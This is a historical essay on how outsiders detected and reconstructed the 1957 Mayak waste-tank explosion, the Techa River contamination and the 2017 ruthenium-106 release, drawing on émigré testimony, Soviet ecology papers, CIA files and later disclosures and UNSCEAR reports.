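A measurement made outside the Soviet Union would have helped the American scientists who later tried to establish what had happened, but they don't cite one. In May 1979 Stanley Auerbach of Oak Ridge National Laboratory briefed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on his team's study. According to the transcript, the commission's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979), the team had used accounts by former Soviet citizens, files released by the CIA, and Soviet papers on radiation in plants and animals. He did not mention air samples from other countries.

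The closest thing to a foreign detection in Soran and Stillman's report is a newspaper story. In April 1958 the Danish paper *Berlingske Tidende*, relying on diplomatic sources in Moscow, reported that a "catastrophic accident" had stopped the latest Soviet weapons tests and raised fallout over neighbouring countries to a dangerous level. The story is weak evidence that anyone had detected the cloud from Mayak, because it appeared more than six months after the tank exploded, concerned bomb tests, and gave no measurement.

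It is still unclear whether anyone abroad recorded the cloud, but a secret reading may exist. When a commissioner asked Auerbach whether he had seen classified intelligence on the accident, he replied that this was a very difficult question for him to address. Kabakchi and colleagues wrote that Western experts, including the intelligence services, had known nothing of an accident on this scale, but the three Russian chemists had little way of knowing what was in American files. If there was such a reading, it did not lead UNSCEAR to report the accident.

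### When measurement from abroad is enough

Measurements made outside a country can substitute for its government's own figures if enough contamination crosses the border to be detected, and if analysts can distinguish it from what is already there and trace it to a source. The Techa waste did not cross a border. Any dust from the 1957 explosion that crossed one would have been indistinguishable from bomb fallout. Chernobyl's cloud met all three conditions in 1986, and instruments in Sweden detected it before the Soviet government announced the accident.

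Some questions require investigators to identify the source of radioactive material more precisely than others. UNSCEAR could work out the world's dose from weapons tests without knowing how much of the fallout came from each country's bombs. But an investigator has to trace the material to a particular place to hold a government to account or to find the people who received the highest doses.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

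On 29 September 2017, filters across eastern Romania picked up ruthenium-106. On 2 October a laboratory in Milan that had also detected it alerted the Ring of Five, an informal network of laboratories in 22 countries that share news of radioactivity in the air. Laboratories in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported it the same day. These first readings were in thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre of air, far above the 0.1 to 10 millionths that the network's instruments can typically detect. The highest reading in Europe, 0.176 becquerels per cubic metre at Zimnicea in Romania, was still too low to harm anyone.

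Five days later the IAEA asked 43 member states for their data and whether they knew of a source. All of them sent data, but none reported an accident. In 2019 Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues published more than 1,120 air readings and about 200 measurements of material on the ground, from about 330 places, in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*. World Nuclear News, in *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*, counted 176 measuring stations in 29 countries. Some of the data came from Russia. Its weather service had announced in November 2017 that it had measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September.

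This time there was no fallout to hide the cloud. Ruthenium-106 is normally absent from the air, and monitoring stations had not detected it since Chernobyl. The cloud contained almost no other radioactive substances, only a trace of ruthenium-103, whereas a reactor accident would have released many. The remaining possibilities were a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel or a manufactured radioactive source. Masson and colleagues estimated the release at 250 trillion becquerels. The ruthenium sources that doctors use to treat eye tumours typically hold less than 10 million becquerels, so a release of that size would have required at least 25 million of them.

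Russian officials suggested that a satellite carrying a ruthenium battery had burned up in the atmosphere. If so, mountain stations should have recorded more ruthenium than valley stations, but they recorded less. On 2 October the reading on the Sonnblick, an Austrian peak of 3,105 m, was about a thirtieth of the reading in Klagenfurt, which lies at a much lower altitude. Space organisations also reported no missing satellite. Ruthenium-106 is a poor choice for a satellite's battery because its half-life is only about a year, and the ruthenium-103, with a half-life of 39 days, would have decayed away during a long orbit.

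The high Romanian readings are better explained by how often stations there changed their filters than by a leak in Romania. They did so every few hours, while many other stations in Europe ran theirs for a week and so diluted the cloud with days of clean air. Once Masson and colleagues put all the readings on a seven-day basis, Romania no longer stood out. Stations across the country, which is about 600 km wide, also picked up the cloud at the same time, so it must have travelled far enough to spread out before it arrived. A weather model traced some of the air that reached Zimnicea on 30 September back to near Mayak on 25 or 26 September. Only two of the paths calculated for that day passed very close to the plant, so the model is stronger evidence for a source in the southern Urals than for Mayak itself.

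ENSREG, the group of European nuclear safety regulators, was more cautious about the location. In its statement *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, it placed the most plausible source between the Volga and the Urals but said that the data were not enough to locate it exactly.

The mixture of isotopes also showed how old the material was. Ruthenium-103 decays much faster than ruthenium-106, so the ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 falls once fuel has left a reactor. If the fuel was ordinary power-station fuel at the end of its life, the ratio in the cloud meant that it had left the reactor only 530 to 590 days earlier, which is unusually recent for reprocessing. Mayak was then trying to make a small, very strong cerium-144 source for SOX, a physics experiment in Italy, and fresh fuel would have helped. According to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from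 Russia*, the organisers cancelled the experiment several months after the release because Mayak could not meet the specifications. The SOX work would explain the fuel's age well, but no published plant records confirm it.

### What Russia denied and what later work settled

The state company Rosatom, which owns Mayak, said there had been no incident at any of its sites. Rosatom's *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content* added that the plant had made no ruthenium-106 sources in 2017, but this does not rule out an accident while it was making a cerium source. Science News' *How a 2017 radioactive plume may be tied to Russia* reports that Rosatom responded to the 2019 study by saying that the national regulator and experts from an independent international inquiry had inspected Mayak in 2017 and found nothing. It is unclear which experts Rosatom meant, because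 the international commission set up by a Russian nuclear safety institute did not meet until January 2018.

The institute's deputy director made a better argument, telling a trade magazine that if Mayak were the source, the soil around it should have contained ruthenium at hundreds of thousands of times the normal level. Investigators found no such levels. Most of the highest deposits on record come from within 20 km of the plant, but they reach only 343 Bq per square metre. A French non-governmental organisation took eight soil samples, none closer than about 16 km, and one indicated a deposit of between 580 and 1,200 Bq per square metre. Masson and colleagues concede that this is less than one would expect near a major release. They suggest that so few samples could have missed the path of the cloud, and that scientists don't fully understand how ruthenium settles when it escapes as a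 gas. The low deposits weaken the case for Mayak, but no other proposed source fits the readings as well.

Stable ruthenium provided a second line of evidence. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, analysed five air filters from Vienna. Two from before the cloud and two from after it held ruthenium isotopes in their natural proportions. In the fifth, which ran from 28 September to 4 October 2017, 65 to 90 per cent of the ruthenium had come from a reactor.

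The proportions also indicated the kind of fuel. Power stations leave fuel in the reactor long enough for plutonium to build up, and by the end more than half of the fissions are in plutonium, which yields heavier ruthenium than uranium does. Operators making plutonium for weapons take the fuel out early. The ruthenium on the Vienna filter matched fully used fuel from a VVER, a type of Russian-designed power reactor. Many countries run VVERs, but few have a reprocessing plant, and Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from one VVER model. Hopp and colleagues concluded that the release most likely came from civilian work at Mayak.

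The 1957 explosion released about 2,700 terabecquerels of ruthenium-106, more than ten times as much as the 2017 accident. The 2017 cloud was easier to find because high-pressure systems over Russia steered it towards the Mediterranean, into a dense network of sensitive instruments, and because the bomb fallout had long since gone. If the wind had blown towards the north-north-east again, Europe might have recorded far less.

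Even with this evidence, outsiders could not settle how large the release was or what had gone wrong. The international commission agreed on about 100 terabecquerels, well under half of Masson and colleagues' figure, and reached no joint conclusion about the source. As of June 2020 no country had accepted responsibility. ENSREG had asked the Russian regulator to allow measurements on site, but the request "did not receive a positive answer". Scientists could tell the type of fuel from a filter in Vienna, but not how much ruthenium the workers at the plant had breathed in.

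## Émigré testimony, published ecology papers and intelligence files

No foreign instrument is known to have revealed the 1957 explosion. The first detailed accounts came from people who had left the Soviet Union, but rumours had reached print much earlier. According to Soran and Stillman, in 1959 an Austrian newspaper reported a serious accident at a Soviet atomic plant, and a 1962 review of nuclear incidents listed an "unconfirmed report of a major reactor incident". Scientists took little notice until 1976.

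### An aside in New Scientist

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist and geneticist, had written a book about Trofim Lysenko, the scientific charlatan whom Stalin backed. The authorities put Medvedev in a psychiatric hospital and later withdrew his citizenship, and from 1973 he lived in London. In a November 1976 New Scientist article about dissident Soviet scientists, he mentioned in passing that a nuclear waste store in the Urals had exploded in 1958, spreading radioactive dust that affected tens of thousands of people and killed hundreds. The nuclear writer Patterson (1979), reviewing Medvedev's later book about the accident, reports that Medvedev had no idea Western experts didn't know about it.

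A few days later Sir John Hill, chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, told a reporter that the story was "rubbish", science fiction and "a figment of the imagination", and newspapers in several countries quoted him. After Medvedev visited Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller and the laboratory's director, Harold Agnew, dismissed his findings and challenged him to produce "concrete evidence".

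American officials had some reason for doubt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* includes a February 1977 memo by W. K. Benson, who worked on intelligence at the US energy agency. Benson thought Medvedev had placed the explosion near Blagoveshchensk, a town across the Urals from the actual site, where the agency knew of no atomic installations. He suggested that Medvedev might be unsure of the location, and added that several vague rumours of a nuclear accident in the region dated from the mid-to-late 1950s.

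In December 1976, Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated to Israel in 1972, supported this account in a letter to the Jerusalem Post. He described driving between Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk. Soran and Stillman date the drive to 1960, while American ecologists who also questioned him date it to 1961. About 100 km from Sverdlovsk, he saw a road sign with instructions not to stop for the next 20 or 30 km and to drive as fast as possible. He saw no villages, herds or crops on either side of the road, only the chimneys of destroyed houses.

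In his reply to Soran and Stillman, Tumerman separated what he had seen from what he had heard. He had seen at least 100 to 150 km² of forbidden land. Many people in the area had told him that an explosion at a military nuclear plant near Kyshtym was responsible and that perhaps hundreds had been killed or injured, but no one knew what had exploded. His letter was good evidence that people had been cleared from a large area, but much weaker evidence about the cause and the casualties.

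### What a contaminated lake gave away

Medvedev answered his critics with published Soviet science. In 1958 one of his former professors had invited him to join a secret station that studied the effects of radioactivity in the affected region. He refused because he would have been banned from publishing, but he remembered which colleagues had gone. Their names disappeared from the journals until the late 1960s, when the censors relaxed. The papers that then appeared described land, water and animals as contaminated "experimentally", without naming the places. Medvedev looked in them for details that no experiment could explain.

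One of his cases was a lake that the Soviet ecologist Il'enko had studied around 1969 and 1970. Stanley Auerbach, of the US government laboratory at Oak Ridge, discussed the case in his 1979 briefing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Il'enko was studying how radioactive substances move between water and sediment. He did not calculate the lake's total contamination, but he gave the concentration of strontium-90 in the water as 0.2 microcuries (7,400 becquerels) per litre.

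Three lakes kept recurring in the Soviet papers, with areas from about 4.5 to 20 km². Suppose that the smallest had an average depth of 2 m. It would hold 9 billion litres, and the strontium-90 in the water alone would come to:

9 × 10^9 litres × 0.2 × 10^-6 curies per litre = 1,800 curies

Any strontium in the mud would add to this. For comparison, Auerbach mentioned an experimental plot of 100 m by 100 m, which would need only 34 curies even at the highest level he had found in the Soviet papers, 3.4 millicuries per square metre. It is hard to see why an ecologist would put fifty times as much into a lake, especially one with a river running through it.

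Studies of animals and trees supported the same conclusion. Soviet scientists had collected 21 contaminated deer, which range widely and must have come from a larger herd, so the contaminated land had to be extensive. In another "experiment", radiation had killed whole stands of mature trees, with the worst damage on the windward side of the forest, as expected if wind had carried the material there. Soviet scientists described such work at an international conference in Geneva in 1971. According to Patterson, Sir John Hill chaired the session, and no one in the audience asked a question about the work.

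Solidarity's *Before Chernobyl*, an article in a London activist magazine, reports that Medvedev counted more than a hundred relevant works in his second New Scientist piece, of June 1977. Papers written in 1968 reported ten years of observations, which put the contamination at about 1958.

Medvedev badly overestimated how much strontium the lake contained. He assumed that it had no outlet and that all the strontium-90 on the surrounding land had drained into it, and arrived at a billion curies. Auerbach objected that the lake did have an outlet and that only part of the strontium could have reached it in ten years. A billion curies was also more than the American waste tanks at Hanford held after decades of military production, and the Soviet Union of 1957 had too few reactors to have produced that much. Auerbach's team put the figure at 100,000 to a million curies. The case for an accident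 did not depend on Medvedev's figure, since even a small fraction of the lower estimate was far too much for an experiment.

### The Oak Ridge study

Medvedev had visited Oak Ridge about a year and a half before that briefing. Three ecologists there, Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, who had themselves contaminated plots of land for research, then repeated his search independently. Their *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979) checked the émigrés' accounts and the heavily edited CIA reports against more than 150 Soviet articles.

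To find the site, they listed the trees, animals, soils and lakes in the papers and compared them with descriptions of Soviet regions. Only one area, in Chelyabinsk province, had the whole combination. A single paper named the province, which confirmed the match.

They also worked out the age of the waste. Cerium-144 loses half its activity in about nine months, far faster than strontium-90, so a large share of cerium indicates young waste. In one study of a contaminated lake, cerium dominated at first, which meant the material was one or two years old when it escaped. Auerbach told the commissioners that this did not fit Medvedev's account of old waste erupting from a burial ground.

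The shortage of caesium was harder to explain. Fresh waste contains roughly equal activities of strontium-90 and caesium-137, but on the contaminated land strontium exceeded caesium by more than a hundred to one. Auerbach thought the caesium could have boiled off in a hot stage of processing, or Soviet engineers could have extracted it to sterilise food. Cochran, Norris and Suokko (1993), in *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia*, describe a more ordinary practice that would have had the same effect. Strontium apparently settled into the sludge in Mayak's tanks, while the plant drained the liquid above it, which held much of the caesium, into Lake Karachay.

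In May 1979 Auerbach still could not exclude years of routine dumping as the source. But the following year *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1980), published in Science, attributed the contamination to fission waste released into the air in the winter of 1957–58. The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'* quotes the paper's main estimates. The release had occurred within 50 km of the town of Kasli and heavily contaminated at least 25 to 100 km². The total area clearly above the level of bomb fallout could exceed 1,000 km². The most likely cause was a chemical explosion of high-level waste from making plutonium.

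At the briefing, Auerbach had defined heavy contamination as about one millicurie or more of strontium-90 per square metre. Twenty-five square kilometres at that level would hold 25,000 curies, or 0.9 PBq, which gives a minimum for the release.

The team could say much less about the effects on people. Auerbach showed the commissioners census figures for the region's cities from 1939 to 1973, and whatever had happened had no visible effect on their growth. A separate American study, *Search of the Russian scientific literature*, looked for descriptions of casualties in Soviet medical journals and underground writing, but found only radiation overdoses of the kind that occur in ordinary work or treatment. This is weak evidence against stories of mass deaths, because the Soviet state kept the medical files on Mayak secret.

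### The argument that waste could not explode

Many American specialists accepted that something had happened, but not that stored waste had exploded. In January 1978 Dale Myers, the under secretary of energy, told a congressional committee chairman that his department's safety analysts could not conceive of a credible accident in which radioactive waste exploded. He admitted that the department had no concrete information on how the Soviet Union had handled its waste in the 1950s, and assumed that Soviet methods were generally similar to American ones. In a 1979 article in Science, quoted in *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), W. Stratton and colleagues called a steam explosion in a tank "most improbable".

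Soran and Stillman made the same assumption in a 1982 report for the Department of Energy and developed the most detailed alternative. They agreed that the area east of Kyshtym was contaminated, but blamed years of careless operation instead of an accident. Leaking reactor fuel had contaminated the cooling water, which ran into the Techa. The plant that dissolved the fuel had a 150 m chimney, and vegetation yellowed and died for 15 to 20 km around it. They attributed this to acid rain from nitrogen oxides, which they thought could account for the "dead" land Tumerman had seen. The authorities had moved the Techa villagers and burned their houses, which would explain the chimneys left standing.

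They also suggested that Mayak had poured waste into a shallow lake bed, where it dried out and the wind scattered the dust. Another possibility they described was an explosion there of ammonium nitrate and a flammable solvent. Such a chemical explosion in nuclear waste would have been close to what actually happened, but they judged a series of minor incidents "embellished by rumor" more probable.

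Some of the testimony was very poor. A former resident recalled red dust that killed leaves, and hospital patients with peeling skin, after an explosion that a friend dated to April 1960. Other informants reported a reactor explosion in 1956. Soran and Stillman were right that hearsay like this could not establish a cause, but they gave less weight than the Oak Ridge team to the isotope measurements, which did not depend on anyone's memory.

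### How the accounts compare with the admission

In June 1989 the Soviet government admitted the explosion and gave its first figures, which can be used to check the earlier accounts. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* gives the area and the number of evacuees, and Deseret News' *ussr admits 57 n blast at weapons plant* reports the chemical cause and a release of about 2 million curies.

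| | Medvedev, 1976–79 | Oak Ridge, 1980 | Los Alamos, 1982 | Soviet admission, 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1958, then winter 1957–58 | Winter 1957–58 | Mostly gradual, from the late 1940s | 1957 |
| Cause | Explosion of buried waste | Probably a chemical explosion of waste | Routine discharges and careless disposal | Chemical explosion in a waste tank |
| Contaminated area | Probably over 2,600 km² | 25–100 km² heavily; perhaps over 1,000 km² in all | Mainly the Techa valley | About 1,000 km² |
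| People moved | Many towns and villages | No figure in the published summary | Villages on the Techa | 10,000 |

Trabalka and colleagues came closest. They had the place and the cause right and missed the date by a few months. Their estimate of the waste's age also holds up, since Cochran and colleagues report that Mayak stored this kind of solution for about a year before treating it again. But their figure of a million curies for Il'enko's lake was probably too high, because that would be half of everything the cloud carried off the site, and most of the cloud was not strontium. Auerbach had acknowledged that the lake might also have received routine discharges.

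Medvedev was right that stored waste had exploded and contaminated a large inhabited area. He estimated a billion curies in one lake, fifty times the 20 million that Cochran and colleagues give for the tank's entire release. He had blamed nuclear reactions and overheating, but in 1979 he listed several other possible causes, including the correct one, the failure of a tank's only cooling system. His claim of hundreds of deaths remains unsupported. Johnston's Archive's *Database of radiological incidents and related events* cites Russian reports of altered blood counts among the most exposed people but no acute radiation injuries. Those reports come from the state that hid the accident, so they don't rule out unrecorded deaths.

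The areas in the table are less comparable than they look, because each depends on how contaminated land had to be to count. The Soviet figure is close to the 1,060 km² that the authorities took out of farming in 1958. Lighter contamination covered 15,000 km² or more, which is larger than even Medvedev's figure.

Soran and Stillman were wrong about the main event but understood more of the wider problem than anyone else. They recognised that the Techa had been dangerously contaminated years before 1957, that the authorities had moved villagers because of it, and that wind could spread dust from a dried-out waste lake, as it did at Lake Karachay in 1967. They overestimated the role of reactor cooling water, as most of the radioactivity in the Techa came from reprocessing.

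The specialists who thought an explosion impossible had reasoned from the American tanks at Hanford and didn't know the chemistry of the Soviet plant. Its chemists used a different process, which left up to 100 grams of sodium nitrate and 80 grams of sodium acetate in each litre of waste. Nitrate supplies oxygen and acetate burns, so the salts became explosive once the tank boiled dry.

### What the CIA knew

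The CIA had reports of the accident within eight months. According to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, an agency message of May 1958 reported that Soviet staff and visitors at the Brussels world fair had independently mentioned an accidental atomic explosion that spring. They said it was widely known at home and, in the usual version, had killed several score people.

A March 1959 report in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission file describes an accident at a plant in Kasli in the winter of 1957. Milk and meat shops in Kamensk-Uralskiy closed as a precaution, and two days later trains and trucks brought in new supplies. Some leading citizens angered their neighbours by carrying small radiation counters that others could not get.

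The most informative report is dated February 1961. Its source had heard in spring 1958 that waste from a nuclear plant near Kyshtym had contaminated large areas north of Chelyabinsk. According to the report, officials checked the food that peasants brought to market, and they had burned down contaminated villages and let the inhabitants take only the clothes they were wearing. A friend had also told the source that the Techa River was highly radioactive as early as 1954, and in August 1960 he saw signs at a bridge forbidding people to drink from it. The CIA therefore had a second-hand account of both the river dumping and the later contamination sixteen years before the public did.

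That account became public in November 1977, after Critical Mass, an American group campaigning on nuclear energy, requested the CIA's files. The agency sent 14 items and withheld 15. Three of the 14 were press or broadcast reports, and only six of the others definitely dated from 1958 to 1961. Another item, from March 1977, describes an empty stretch of road 100 km from Sverdlovsk, with warning signs and the chimneys of destroyed houses. The details match Tumerman's published letter so closely that he was probably the source, which would mean the item is not independent evidence.

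Critical Mass accused the CIA of hiding the accident for nearly twenty years, and people have proposed several motives. Solidarity's writer thought that the Western nuclear establishment cared more about protecting its industry's reputation than about scoring points against the Soviet Union. The CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident*, a secret memo to the agency's director in October 1978, provides some evidence for this. Advisers had suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated stories. The memo recommends against it because the CIA might "get caught in the middle" of the "intense debate" in the United States about nuclear power and waste storage.

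The memo is direct evidence of why the agency stayed quiet in 1978, but it doesn't explain the previous twenty years of silence. Disbelief played a part. The memo called a massive explosion in a waste store "scientifically incredible" and dismissed most of the intelligence reports as exaggerated hearsay. Another motive was protecting informants. The CIA gave this as a legal ground for withholding documents, and it would have been a strong reason for silence in the 1950s and 1960s, when the agency was collecting reports from people with contacts in a closed region. No document shows that the agency suppressed the story at the request of the nuclear industry.

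### Why UNSCEAR still left it out

By July 1980 anyone could read Medvedev's book, the released CIA reports and the Oak Ridge paper in Science. UNSCEAR's 1982 and 1988 reports still left out Mayak. The committee has published no explanation for the omission, so any account of the reasons is an inference.

Lack of evidence is a reasonable explanation for the absence of a dose estimate. The Oak Ridge team had worked from data on deer, fish and soil, not people, and its estimate for one lake spanned a factor of ten. Soran and Stillman disputed the cause in 1982, the year of the report, and Soviet officials were still denying everything. In 1978, an American delegation on reactor safety had shown its Soviet hosts a New York Times article about the accident. The hosts replied that they knew nothing of it and dealt only with peaceful power stations. But weak evidence for a dose does not justify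 omitting the subject. The committee could have stated that a large area in the Urals was contaminated and that it had no data on the people who had lived there.

The rules on sources probably did not prevent this. An émigré's letter would not qualify under a strict reading of the 1955 resolution, but by 1977 the committee was also using scientific literature. A paper in Science qualified as that, as did the Soviet ecology papers behind it. Even under a strict reading, the United States could probably have submitted the Oak Ridge study, since a government laboratory had produced it, but there is no sign that it did.

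The need for agreement is harder to assess. The Soviet delegates could hardly have accepted a paragraph on an accident that Moscow denied, but the committee could have included one and recorded their objection in a footnote, as it had done in 1958. No known record shows that any delegation proposed including the accident or that the Soviet delegation blocked it.

The head of Britain's atomic energy authority had ridiculed the Urals story, and the US Department of Energy was telling Congress that waste could not credibly explode. These public denials may have discouraged the British and American delegates from raising the matter, though no document connects the denials with the committee's work.

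The two reports left out weapons-material plants in every country, so a reason specific to the Soviet accident cannot explain the whole omission. A chapter on such plants would have required the United States, Britain and France to report on their own as well. The most likely explanation is that the evidence was too thin for a dose estimate and that no member government wanted to raise the subject. The first part is based on the published studies, but the second is a guess from the governments' behaviour. The committee's working papers from 1977 to 1988 could confirm or refute that guess.

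## Records released after 1989 and the revised assessments

UNSCEAR needed the Soviet government's own records before it could publish figures for Mayak, and the government began to release them only after Chernobyl.

### Chernobyl and the Vienna meeting

On the morning of 28 April 1986, two days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station about 1,100 km away. The staff first looked for a leak at their own plant, but other Swedish stations were detecting the same substances. The Soviet news agency announced an accident that evening in a few sentences. In *Nuclear Reactor Accidents*, Bodanski (2004) quotes the political scientist James Goldgeier, who wrote that European governments quickly pointed out how far Moscow's first reports understated the danger.

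The Soviet Union could not credibly deny the Chernobyl accident once the radioactive cloud had crossed its border. In the last week of August 1986, a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov presented a long technical report at an IAEA meeting in Vienna and discussed it with foreign experts for five days. The delegation's frankness impressed many of them, but its account was selective. It blamed mainly the reactor's operators, and the IAEA's safety advisers largely accepted this. The advisers revised their account in 1992, after Soviet investigators had disclosed more about the reactor's design. The control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power as they were inserted, which Soviet designers had known since 1983.

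### The admission about the Urals

The new openness did not yet extend to Mayak, where no foreign radiation reading had forced the government to disclose the explosion. *Nuclear accidents in the former Soviet Union*, an American military study from the Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute, dates the first official admission to June 1989, almost 32 years after the explosion.

By 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness had loosened censorship, and elections that March had brought critics of the government into a new parliament. In Chelyabinsk, residents were opposing a plan to build the South Urals nuclear power station beside Mayak. Officials who wanted to persuade them that it would be safe could hardly go on denying an accident that many families remembered. Denying it abroad had also become mostly pointless, since Trabalka and colleagues had published its location and probable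 cause nine years earlier. It is hard to say how much each of these factors mattered, but the local campaign helps explain why the government admitted the accident when it did.

The ministry that ran Mayak also had a practical reason to disclose the 1957 release. Chernobyl had contaminated large areas of farmland, and Mayak's scientists had spent thirty years learning how to manage such land. From 6 to 10 November 1989, the IAEA held a symposium in Vienna on recovering from nuclear accidents, where Soviet specialists presented the Urals as a case others could learn from. Boris Nikipelov, a senior official of the ministry, described how the authorities had dealt with the consequences of the release. Other papers covered its medical effects and how the contaminated trace had formed.

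These papers were about the explosion. The government was slower to discuss the Techa, where the contamination came from years of deliberate dumping and not from one failure of a cooling system. By 1991 Soviet researchers were giving figures for the river too. In September of that year Anatoly Tsyb, one of 50 medical specialists investigating the region, told reporters about all three releases and estimated that they had affected more than 400,000 people, according to Deseret News' *Was '57 N-blast in Urals worse than Chernobyl's*. The Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute gives a total of over half a million. The numbers that UNSCEAR and other researchers use come to less:

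28,000 on the Techa + 273,000 in the 1957 trace + 40,000 around Lake Karachay = 341,000

Some people belonged to both of the last two groups, which would reduce the total further. The higher estimates probably include people farther downstream, whose doses were much lower.

In late November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, the government declared a national disaster emergency in the area. The declaration gave the region a claim to aid from the central government, so local officials who had once had every reason to keep quiet now had a reason to publicise the damage. This could encourage them to give high estimates of it, but it does not affect the measurements from the 1950s, which Mayak's staff had made for their own use.

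### What the records contained

The Soviet state had known almost from the start that the Techa was contaminated. In the summer of 1951 surveyors found heavy contamination along the river's bed and flood plain. The villagers of Metlino, 7 km downstream of the discharge point, were the most exposed. Gamma radiation on parts of the riverbank there reached 5 roentgens an hour, enough to give a person about as much radiation in an hour as they would get from natural sources in twenty years. That September Mayak began to send the waste to Lake Karachay instead.

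Outsiders had reason to wonder whether the newly released discharge figures had been falsified. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* (1993), published by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, describes a way to check them. Mayak had put about 300,000 curies each of strontium-90 and caesium-137 into the river by the end of 1951. A reactor produces both substances along with plutonium, so the amount of waste indicates how much plutonium the plant had extracted.

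The calculation is short. Three hundred thousand curies is about 1.1 × 10^16 Bq. A reactor that runs at one megawatt for one day splits about 2.7 × 10^21 atoms. About 5.8 per cent of the splits in its uranium fuel yield strontium-90, a larger share than in a bomb. With the decay rate used earlier for bomb fallout, one megawatt-day makes:

2.7 × 10^21 × 0.058 × 7.6 × 10^-10 ≈ 1.2 × 10^11 Bq

Dividing the strontium in the river by this amount gives the heat that the reactors must have produced:

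1.1 × 10^16 ÷ 1.2 × 10^11 ≈ 92,000 megawatt-days

A reactor of this kind makes roughly a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so the waste corresponds to over 90 kg of plutonium. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* puts it at 100 kg, which agrees with a separate estimate from reactor operating data. If Mayak had understated its dumping by a factor of five, the river figure would have implied far too little plutonium. The check is limited because the reactor data also came from Russia, and because it covers only two of the substances in the waste and does not show how much of them reached the villagers' food.

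Soviet doctors had followed the riverside villagers for forty years. *Analysis of chronic radiation sickness cases in the population of the southern Urals*, written by a contractor for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, summarises their results. The contract dates from 1992, within three years of the first admission. Between 1952 and 1961 the doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness, an illness they attributed to prolonged exposure, in 940 of the 28,000 people. They had been forbidden to tell these patients what might be wrong with them.

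The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority (2008) lists works from 1993, 1995 and 1997 among those that confirmed the releases. A joint Norwegian-Russian group wrote the 1997 work.

Information about two other Soviet plutonium complexes, at Krasnoyarsk and Tomsk in Siberia, also became public, and *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, UNSCEAR's 2000 annex, gives the details. Two of the Krasnoyarsk reactors drew cooling water from the Yenisei, passed it once through the core and returned it to the river. Traces of the contamination reach the estuary, about 2,000 km away. UNSCEAR estimates the collective dose for 1958–1991 at 1,200 man-sievert, 70 per cent of it from eating fish. Individuals received between 0.05 and 2.3 mSv a year, and the highest doses were about equal to those from natural sources. The Tomsk complex, the largest of the three, accounted for 200 man-sievert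 over almost the same period. Researchers calculated the Krasnoyarsk dose from radioactive material in the water, the fish and the flood plain. They could have done this decades earlier, without any discharge records, if the government had let them sample the river.

UNSCEAR published its first information on Mayak thirty-six years after the 1957 accident there, but took only seven years to describe a minor accident at the Tomsk chemical plant. On 6 April 1993 the plant released radioactive material that settled on the snow in a strip 35 to 45 km long. The only village in its path was Georgievka, with 73 inhabitants. Investigators calculated that someone who lived there for fifty years would receive 0.2 to 0.3 mSv from the ground, about a tenth of one year's natural dose.

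### The International Chernobyl Project

In October 1989, a few weeks before the Vienna symposium, the Soviet government asked the IAEA to organise an outside assessment of the areas around Chernobyl where people still lived. Officials had proposed to move people only if they would receive more than 350 mSv over a lifetime. Many villagers, local politicians and scientists in Ukraine and Belarus thought this limit was far too high and did not trust the estimates behind it. The government hoped they would believe foreign experts.

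About 200 specialists from 25 countries took part in the International Chernobyl Project, led by the Japanese physician Itsuzo Shigematsu, and reported in May 1991. The IAEA describes the study as independent and says it focused on whether mass relocation should continue. The agency also concedes that there were "unavoidable constraints on the time, manpower and funds available".

The project is a rare case in which outsiders could test a government's radiation figures with their own measurements. They handed out thousands of dosimeters, measured the caesium in thousands of people's bodies and checked the official contamination maps, which they found broadly sound. The official doses, however, were too high. The experts estimated that people in the surveyed settlements would receive 80 to 160 mSv over the seventy years after the accident, while the Soviet estimate was 150 to 400 mSv. Soviet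 scientists had deliberately chosen cautious assumptions, particularly about how much contaminated food people would eat. A government that had hidden the contamination of the Techa for forty years was now overstating doses, so it would be a mistake to correct every official figure in the same direction.

The medical results caused more trouble. Doctors examined more than 1,300 people in contaminated and uncontaminated settlements and found much illness in both, but no disorder they could attribute directly to radiation. They did warn that the number of thyroid tumours in children might rise detectably in future.

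The study left out the two groups with the highest doses: the hundreds of thousands of cleanup workers and the people the authorities had already evacuated. This made sense for deciding whether to move the remaining villagers, but many readers took the result as an assessment of the whole accident. The sample was also too small to detect a rare disease. If childhood thyroid cancer had risen to one case a year in every 10,000 children, a survey of a few hundred children would probably have found none.

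### UNSCEAR's figures before and after

UNSCEAR's 1993 report was the first to take account of the Soviet disclosures about Mayak. Bodanski cites it for the evacuation and the dose from the explosion. The table compares the treatment of the two largest releases over time.

| UNSCEAR report | Techa River, 1949–1956 | Tank explosion, 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1988 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1993 | Summary of the available information on local people's exposure | 10,730 people evacuated; about 2,500 man-sievert |
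| 2000, annex on man-made sources | 100 PBq released; 6,200 man-sievert to the most exposed population | 74 PBq released off the site; 273,000 people in the contaminated area |
| 2008, report to the General Assembly | No figures | No figures |

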